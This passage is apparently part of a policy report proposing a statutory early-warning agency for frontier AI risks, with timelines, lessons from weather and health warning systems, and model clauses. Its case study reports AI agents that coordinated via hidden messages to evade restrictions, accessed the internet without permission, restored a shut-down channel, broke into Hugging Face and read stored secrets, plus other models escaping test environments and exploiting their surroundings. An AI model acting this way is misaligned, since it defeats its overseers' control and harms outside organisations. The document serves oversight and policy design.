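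The table combines accounts from Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's statement (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time | Yes answers available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 May | OpenAI starts testing the research model; agents soon begin leaving one another messages about getting round their restrictions | Apparently nobody | None |
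| Late May | An internal team sees the messages, and agents using the internet without permission | Some OpenAI staff | New; could spread |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue | OpenAI's responders | New; could spread |
| 4–6 July | Agents cause an outage; OpenAI investigates, repairs the flaw they had used and resumes work | OpenAI's investigators | New; could spread; others need to act |
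| About 8 July | Agents restore their message board by another route | Apparently nobody | The same three |
| Probably 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them within days | Hugging Face, but not whose agents they were | All four, if anyone had combined the facts |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and says it has told the police | The public | All four |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible | The public | All four |

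By this reading, OpenAI should have notified the agency in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. Agents that used the internet without permission could plainly affect other organisations, and agents that cooperated to get round their restrictions looked new. But a member of staff could have argued that escaping was no longer new, because an early version of Mythos had escaped from an isolated system in April after a researcher challenged it to, as KQED notes. In that case, only one answer would have been yes, and OpenAI would have had no duty to notify anyone until July.

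By 6 July the case was much clearer, because other companies used the software with the flaw. The agency could have told the software's maker and users about the flaw confidentially. A public warning would have been harder to justify, since OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem and nobody yet knew of harm to an outsider.

It was due by 16 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement. Anyone running an online service had reason to check for similar activity, and OpenAI later disclosed that the agents had got into accounts on four other services.

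Earlier notification might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI's responders received an alert two weeks beforehand and decided that the test could continue. An outside official with the same facts might have made the same mistake, and the draft gives the agency no power to stop a test. OpenAI concluded in August that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight.

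The agency would have been most useful for connecting the two companies' information. Hugging Face did not know who was running the AI agents that had attacked it. OpenAI knew that its agents had escaped but, according to Axios, discovered the connection only when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. An agency with a notification from OpenAI and a report from Hugging Face could have asked by 16 July whether the two incidents were connected. Sabin reports that on 19 July agents broke into part of OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, which an earlier match might have prevented. The draft obliges only developers to report, so it would also need a way for victims to do so.

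Earlier warning might also have prompted other developers to check their own tests. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs and reported on 30 July that three of its models had escaped in similar ways (Faegre Drinker, 2026). There were also earlier signs outside OpenAI. Researchers reported in September that the company's agents had taken over Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May (CNA, *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, 2026).

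### Where the draft fails

Almost any new frontier model could produce two yes answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, describes a model that "advances the frontier" in several fields and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Its capabilities are new and, without the safeguards, could cause severe harm. Those are two yes answers, so the company would have to notify the agency, as it would for later models.

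The number of notifications wouldn't necessarily overwhelm an agency. If the number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations rises from about 33 in mid-2025 to between 103 and 306 at the end of 2028, developers will add roughly 20 to 80 a year. By comparison, WHO assessed 472 events in 2025. The greater danger is that officials get used to routine notifications and read an important one carelessly.

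One remedy is to require a yes to the fourth question, on whether others need to act now. Mythos would still qualify, and Fable 5.1 probably wouldn't. But OpenAI's duty to notify would then have arisen in early July, about a week before the break-in, instead of in late May. The agency would have had five weeks' less warning in the one case where it most needed the time.

A short list of events that always require notification would do less damage. The IHR have one for smallpox and a few other diseases. An AI list could include any case in which a model gains unauthorised access to a system outside its test environment. OpenAI would then have had to report in late May, however its staff interpreted "new". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* matches the breach to an existing set of warning signs for loss of control, such as a model acquiring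 resources without authorisation. Those signs could help a drafter write the list. The list shouldn't include every attempt to cheat on a test, because METR's findings suggest that such attempts are too common.

Gradual change is harder to catch. According to the AI Security Institute, the best models could barely complete beginners' hacking tasks two years before Mythos, and none completed an expert task before April 2025. Mythos completed 73% of the expert tasks. A developer that compared each model only with the previous one might have found nothing new at most steps. During one training run at OpenAI, Sabin reports, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools didn't work, and were sometimes rewarded for it. There may have been no particular day when this behaviour became new.

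The first question could instead be whether a capability is new compared with the best model of a year earlier. That would catch gradual progress, but it would also require notice of nearly every release, which is the problem the other changes were meant to solve. Regular reports are a better way to track gradual progress. According to METR, California already requires large developers to send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every quarter. Those reports could compare current models with a fixed starting point.

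Even then, each developer would report only on its own models. The danger that Britain's AI Security Institute described to the Prime Minister in November came from progress across the whole field, which no company would have had to cover in its answers to the questionnaire. The agency would have to answer the questionnaire for the whole field, on dates set in advance.

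## Which features carry over to AI and which do not

Besides defining what triggers a warning, the laws on storms, outbreaks and financial crises name an agency, set deadlines for reports, grade the agency's statements and require somebody to respond to them. Each feature depends on a condition in its field. For example, outsiders can check a storm forecast because anybody can measure rain. AI meets some of these conditions fairly well and others hardly at all.

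### Features that suit AI

Naming an agency to give warnings helps only if its staff can judge the evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have such staff, but no law gives either the job of warning. In Britain many regulators deal with some of AI's harms, but "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI", according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Under the House Science Committee's bill text (2026), the American center's director "shall carry out" a list of tasks, such as evaluating protection against tampering and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). A drafter could add a duty to warn to that list.

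The agency that issues warnings need not be a regulator, and there is a case for separating the two jobs. A body that approves models before release would sometimes have to warn about a model it had approved, and so admit a mistake. An intelligence agency has a different conflict of interest, because it may want to exploit a newly discovered vulnerability in foreign computers before anyone fixes it.

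A notification deadline works only if the law can identify who must report and punish them for failing to do so. This is easier for AI than for health, because a legislature can fine a company, whereas WHO cannot fine a state. But most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out. A British deadline would bind those firms only if Parliament tied it to something Britain controls, such as the right to sell to British customers.

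*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an American early-warning system, lists hired testers, independent researchers and government evaluators, as well as developers, among those who discover dangers. If a law put the reporting deadline only on developers, a hired tester could legally stay quiet, and a contract might require it.

Graded statements are useful when evidence builds up in stages and recipients can act differently at each stage. The signs at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach built up over about six weeks, so an agency could have begun with the equivalent of a Danish observation. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, would establish a "graduated response framework" for cyber incidents driven by AI, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Graded warnings would be more useful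 if each level corresponded to a level of response, as in Japan, where a Level 4 warning prompts mayors to order an evacuation.

An act-or-explain rule works only if the recipient of a warning can act on it and would be harmed by giving a poor explanation. Large AI developers meet both conditions. In a House of Lords exchange printed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that the British institute had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic released "the model" regardless. The minister confirmed only that the institute had tested both. Under an act-or-explain rule, Anthropic would have had to say what it had fixed and why it considered the remaining weaknesses acceptable. It may have had good answers, since testers find some way round most models' safeguards, but the House of Lords could have discussed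 them.

The right to publish carries over, but much of the agency's evidence belongs to the companies it may warn about. The draft Great American AI Act would make developers publish a risk report on each new frontier model. Developers could redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to Rep. Obernolte's office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Those grounds cover most of what a warning would contain. Liam Byrne told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A workable rule would always let the agency publish its conclusions but let developers ask it to withhold supporting evidence. For example, the agency could publish its finding that a model can break into hospital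 networks, and the developer could ask it to leave out how.

Review after a major event depends on surviving records, and AI events may be easier to review than weather events. Agents leave logs, and investigators can run the same model on the same task again, while meteorologists cannot rerun a storm. However, developers control the logs, so the law has to require them to keep those records. Nextgov reports that the Kill Switch Act would require forensic records to be preserved.

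Someone independent also has to start the review. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a new House caucus plans to bring together developers, experts and officials to brief lawmakers after security incidents. Such briefings could be quick, but the developer would be explaining its own accident. Britain had even less in place. On 4 September, more than six weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach, the AI minister was still being asked, in a letter published by UK Parliament, which reporting requirements applied to such incidents.

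### Observation without consent

Weather services can measure the atmosphere without anyone's permission. An AI agency can examine models similarly only if they are open-weight and their developers have already released them. By then everyone else can use them too, so the agency has less lead time for a warning. With closed models, the agency sees only what the developer shows it, unless a law requires more access.

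Several proposals would give officials more information. A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would compel developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, would instead license private organisations to assess very large developers' safety frameworks, governance and monitoring of risk. These assessments would be useful, but they would mainly examine a company's precautions rather than measure the danger itself.

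Burnham suggested on 30 November that independent experts could be "embedded within the AI labs". Permanent inspectors would be most like a weather station, because they would observe the labs even when nothing unusual was happening. American bank examiners already work permanently inside the largest banks. But examiners can notice problems without getting anyone to fix them, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank.

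Operators of power grids, hospitals and telephone networks are another source of evidence. In March 2026 a member of Parliament asked how the British institute systematically receives information about AI incidents in critical infrastructure. The minister pointed to the institute's collaboration with leading developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but those developers would not necessarily hear of a fault at a water company. Regulators could flag every incident involving a machine-learning system and pass it to the institute. The institute could then notice if the same fault appeared in a water company and a hospital.

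### Too few events to keep score

Suppose an AI agency issues ten warnings and a harmful event follows one of them. Its observed hit rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. If the true rate were 44.5%, the agency would still have a 2.5% chance of one hit or none in ten warnings. If it were 0.25%, the agency would have a 2.5% chance of at least one hit. This record is therefore too short to show whether the agency is nearly always wrong or right almost half the time.

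Ten hits in 100 warnings would narrow the likely hit rate to between about 5% and 18%. At ten warnings a year, issuing 100 would take a decade, and by then the models, the tests and most of the staff would have changed. The National Weather Service issues about 3,000 tornado warnings a year, enough to estimate its annual hit rate to within two percentage points.

An agency could build a track record faster by also forecasting smaller events that can be checked within months. It might give an 80% chance that an open-weight model will match a certain score on a hacking test by June, or a 30% chance that testers will break a new safeguard within eight weeks. With 50 such forecasts a year, outsiders could soon check whether events the agency called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time. Bad results would be a reason to doubt its larger claims, but good results would not prove that it can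 foresee a catastrophe, because predicting test scores and predicting harm are different skills.

### Thresholds that go out of date

The American wind threshold for severe thunderstorms has stayed the same for years because the nature of wind does not change. AI capabilities can change within months, and for some dangers nobody has agreed on what to measure. In discussing plans for a federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control do not exist yet and will probably take years to develop. It also raises the concern that Congress will override state laws before those metrics are ready.

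A statute can deal with this by listing the dangers and letting the agency set the thresholds, which it would republish every six months. An agency under pressure could keep raising the thresholds, so the statute could also require it to publish each model's result under both the old and new thresholds. Otherwise a change of method can make the results look better, as it did for the Weather Service's lead times.

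### Where is the basement?

A tornado warning works because people know what to do when they hear it. Whether an AI warning could work the same way depends on the danger. The table draws mainly on the responses listed in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*.

| Danger | Who could act | What they could do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Software makers, and organisations that use the software | Find and repair flaws, restrict access | Too many repairs at once |
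| Biological weapons | DNA synthesis companies, health agencies | Screen orders, develop vaccines and treatments | Screening may miss a sequence unlike any known pathogen |
| Theft of a model | The developer | Strengthen security around the weights | Outsiders can do little, and nobody can recall a stolen copy |
| Loss of control | The developer, companies that rent out computing power, governments | Contain the model, shut it down or refuse to run it | No agreed procedure, and often no legal power |

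People warned of hacking can protect themselves, much as people warned of a storm can go to a basement, but the protection takes weeks to put in place. Loss of control over AI is the hardest case. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister was asked how the British government coordinates its preparations for loss of control. The minister replied on 5 March 2026 that experts take the possibility seriously and that the AI Security Institute is researching it. Research may eventually produce a procedure for responding, but a department that received a warning tomorrow would need one immediately.

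The Kill Switch Act would create at least part of a procedure. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to use those means after consulting two other senior officials (Rep. Lieu's office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). Companies that broke the law could pay up to $20 million a day, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*, which cites a Politico report. A switch works on a model running on computers its developer controls, but it would not work on copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded.

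Ordinary people could do very little with a warning about loss of control over AI, beyond preparing as they might for any long power cut. A drafter should therefore direct these warnings first to the few organisations that can intervene. Warning the public would still have a political use, since voters can press a government to act.

### When the warning itself does harm

Telling the world that a model can find flaws in banking software also tells criminals what to look for. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* argues that defenders have time only if hostile people don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. For loss of control, it adds that security must also be good enough to contain the model.

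When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, publicity was fairly safe because only selected partners could use the model. If the same capability appeared in an open-weight model, secrecy would be the only protection, and a public warning would remove it. The agency would do better to tell software makers first. The secret still would not last long, because attackers could run the same tests, so the law should limit how long the agency can delay the public warning.

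Warnings can also move share prices. In January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day, without any official warning, after investors took notice of a cheap, capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A formal warning that named a listed company could have a comparable effect, and anyone who knew of it beforehand could profit. A warning that a model is dangerously capable might even help the company that makes it, since customers would learn how capable the model is.

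Statistical agencies have long published market-moving figures at announced times and restricted who sees them first. An AI agency could publish warnings when markets are closed and bar its staff from trading in the shares concerned. It should consider price effects only in deciding when to publish. Otherwise every developer could cite them as a reason to withhold a warning, and the largest developers would have the strongest case.

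### Proposals for early warning

The 2024 coordinated-disclosure scheme is the most developed proposal of this kind. It is based on interviews with 66 experts and adapts the practice of reporting software flaws privately before making them public. The scheme covers "dual-use" capabilities, which could seriously threaten security or public safety but may also help defenders.

The finder of a capability, usually the developer, would report it to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the noteworthy ones to defenders, such as the agency responsible for the systems at risk. In one example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer reports this to the coordinator, which alerts the federal cybersecurity agency, and the agency checks the result itself.

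The example anticipated Mythos by almost two years. In 2026, however, Anthropic briefed officials voluntarily. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, accepted that "good actors" would do this, but warned that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm" (Rep. Gottheimer's office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*).

Under the scheme, Congress would designate the coordinator and strengthen developers' duty to report. Warnings would go first to people who can build defences and later to the public. That suits hacking, where secrecy allows time for repairs, better than it suits loss of control. The proposal itself found that no agency was clearly responsible for dangers such as deception by models or their ability to act independently, so a coordinator who received a report on one of these might have nobody to send it to. The proposal also assumes that tests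 of dangerous capabilities exist and will improve. It was meant to repair a reporting system that President Biden had set up by executive order, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 come closer to legislation. The Commons committee that Byrne chairs published its report on 18 November, five weeks after hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The report's summary lists ten gaps in British law, including no statutory access to models, no mandatory incident reporting, no power to halt deployment and too little protection for whistleblowers. It also sets out five approaches, one of which is a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

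Neither list includes a duty on a public body to warn, though the committee's diagnosis supports one. The committee notes that the AI Security Institute "is not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee disclosure of incidents or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. If Parliament filled all ten gaps, officials would learn much more about dangerous models but could still choose not to warn anyone.

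Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September. It would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) full access to powerful models before release, so that the agency could test whether they help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons (Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). Mills does not say what the NSA would have to disclose, so it is unclear whether the bill contains a duty to warn. If it doesn't, adding one would be awkward, because the NSA also breaks into foreign systems and keeps most of what it knows classified.

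Senate negotiators have discussed a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care would not, by itself, require any official to warn others when a company fails to take care.

### Would officials warn too often?

Officials with a duty to warn may protect themselves by warning about everything, depending on how they are blamed for mistakes. Suppose an official receives blame M for missing an event and blame F for a false alarm. If the probability of the event is p, the official's expected blame is p × M for staying silent and (1 − p) × F for warning. An official who wants to minimize blame therefore warns whenever p is above F/(F + M).

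If a missed event brings 99 times as much blame as a false alarm, the official warns at any probability above 1%. If it brings only four times as much, because ministers and companies punish false alarms harshly, the official waits until the probability passes 20%. The right threshold in the earlier flood example was 5%, which an official would choose only if a missed event brought exactly 19 times as much blame. So a legal duty to warn can produce too many warnings or too few, and the penalties for each kind of error matter as much as the law's mandatory wording.

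Over-reporting by companies is a more likely problem than over-warning by officials. According to the 2024 scheme, vague definitions would cause it, since a company that fears liability for silence will report everything. The scheme compares this danger to the difficulties of the American hotline for reports of child sexual abuse material. An agency can reduce over-reporting by publishing examples of what it doesn't want and by fining companies only for failing to report events on a short list. As with notifications to WHO, some excess is tolerable at this stage.

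Evidence from public weather warnings suggests that a modest rise in false alarms does little damage to trust, but it comes from people who have seen tornadoes. People who had heard ten AI warnings and seen no harm might lose trust sooner, though nobody has tested this.

### Is a warning empty without the power to act?

The peer who raised the release of Fable 5 and Mythos wanted the institute to be able to delay or prevent a launch. The National Weather Service can save lives without any power over the people it warns because they want to survive a tornado. An AI developer, however, may want to release its model despite a warning. Finland's decade of mortgage warnings is closer to the AI case, because advice that costs money to follow tends to need some power to enforce it.

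The power to act on a warning need not belong to the agency that issues it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, an existing power written for other purposes, to restrict two leading Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, after someone had reportedly found a way round their safeguards. Anthropic now needed licences to give foreigners access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mills, Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day.

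The episode shows a risk of improvising, because a rule aimed at foreigners also cut off American users who were complying with the law. But it weakens the objection that a warning is useless until Congress creates a new power to stop models, because a warning in the United States could go to officials who already have such a power. The objection largely holds in Britain, where the Commons committee lists the lack of this power among its ten gaps.

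If the agency that issues warnings also had a veto, developers would fight every warning because it could lead to a ban, and the agency would want more proof before issuing one. The agency could warn earlier if its warnings had no automatic legal consequence. The better arrangement is to let one body warn on suspicion and require another body, which has the power to act, to respond within days.

### Will the warner soften its words?

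An institute that depends on developers for access to their models has a reason to soften its criticism of them. It can lose that access, as the British institute temporarily did with Anthropic's newest model in September. Developers don't need to make threats, because staff who hope to test next year's model can see that a harsh report might jeopardize their access.

The record so far is mixed. The same institute published Mythos's hacking results in April, and in November it wrote bluntly to the Prime Minister about current safety techniques. But the public passages of that letter criticise the whole field and name no company, which is the easiest kind of criticism for a dependent body to make.

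A statutory right of access would remove most of the agency's dependence on developers, though staff might still hope for jobs at the companies they test, which pay far more. The agency could also publish every change a developer asks it to make to a report, including those it rejects. Developers would still ask for factual corrections, but would probably request fewer other changes. Outsiders could then see where a report had been softened at a developer's request.

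### Model clauses

The clauses below are illustrations. Each adapts a rule from an existing agency or legal regime, but none comes from an existing bill. "The Agency" means whichever body the law names, and the time limits are starting points for debate.

| Clause | Borrowed from | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The Agency shall monitor advanced AI models and shall issue a warning when it finds a significant danger to the public. | European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) | The Agency can avoid the duty by never finding a danger "significant". |
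| 2. The Agency shall publish criteria for the dangers listed in this Act, after consulting those who would have to respond, and shall warn when a model meets them. It shall review them every six months and report results under both the old and the new criteria. | Japan Meteorological Agency, for emergency warnings | Nobody can yet write good criteria for loss of control. |
| 3. A developer shall notify the Agency within 24 hours after any employee or contractor first observes a reportable event. | World Health Organization (WHO), for notification by states | A developer may avoid looking, and a foreign one may ignore the law. |
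| 4. The Agency may act on information from any person and shall protect that person's identity. It shall ask the developer to reply within 24 hours and may proceed without a reply. | WHO, for unofficial reports, with stronger protection for sources | Rivals and people betting on a fall in share prices may send false reports. |
| 5. The Agency may, with written reasons, require a developer to provide access to any model and its records. | US Office of Financial Research | The Agency must already suspect enough to know what to ask for. |
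| 6. The Agency shall label each statement an observation, a warning or a recommendation. It shall state the probability and period to which the statement applies, and withdraw it when it is no longer necessary. | Denmark's Systemic Risk Council for the labels, Japan for withdrawal | A nervous Agency may issue observations when it should warn. |
| 7. The addressee of a recommendation shall, within 14 days, follow it or publish its reasons for not doing so. | ESRB and Denmark, with a shorter deadline | A well-written excuse costs little unless another body can act on it. |
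| 8. No official or developer may require the Agency to obtain approval before it publishes a warning, and no agreement on access may limit this right. | US Office of Financial Research, for testimony to Congress | The government can still dismiss the head of the Agency afterwards. |
| 9. The Agency may withhold a warning, or details that would help an attacker, for up to 90 days if it immediately tells those who can reduce the danger. It shall publish the number of warnings it withholds. | ESRB's confidential warnings, with a time limit from software security | Attackers may discover the danger before the 90 days are over. |
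| 10. Each large developer and each operator of critical infrastructure shall name a person whom the Agency can reach at any hour and who may take agreed protective action without further approval. | WHO's National Focal Points | For some dangers nobody has agreed on any action. |
| 11. The Agency shall publish a report on the whole field every three months. | Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which reports twice a year | The Agency can bury a serious danger among minor ones. |
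| 12. After every major event, and for a random sample of decisions not to warn each year, an outside reviewer shall publish what the Agency knew and what it did. Developers shall preserve the relevant records. | National Weather Service's assessments, with the sample added | The reviewer can recommend reforms, but only the legislature can pay for them. |
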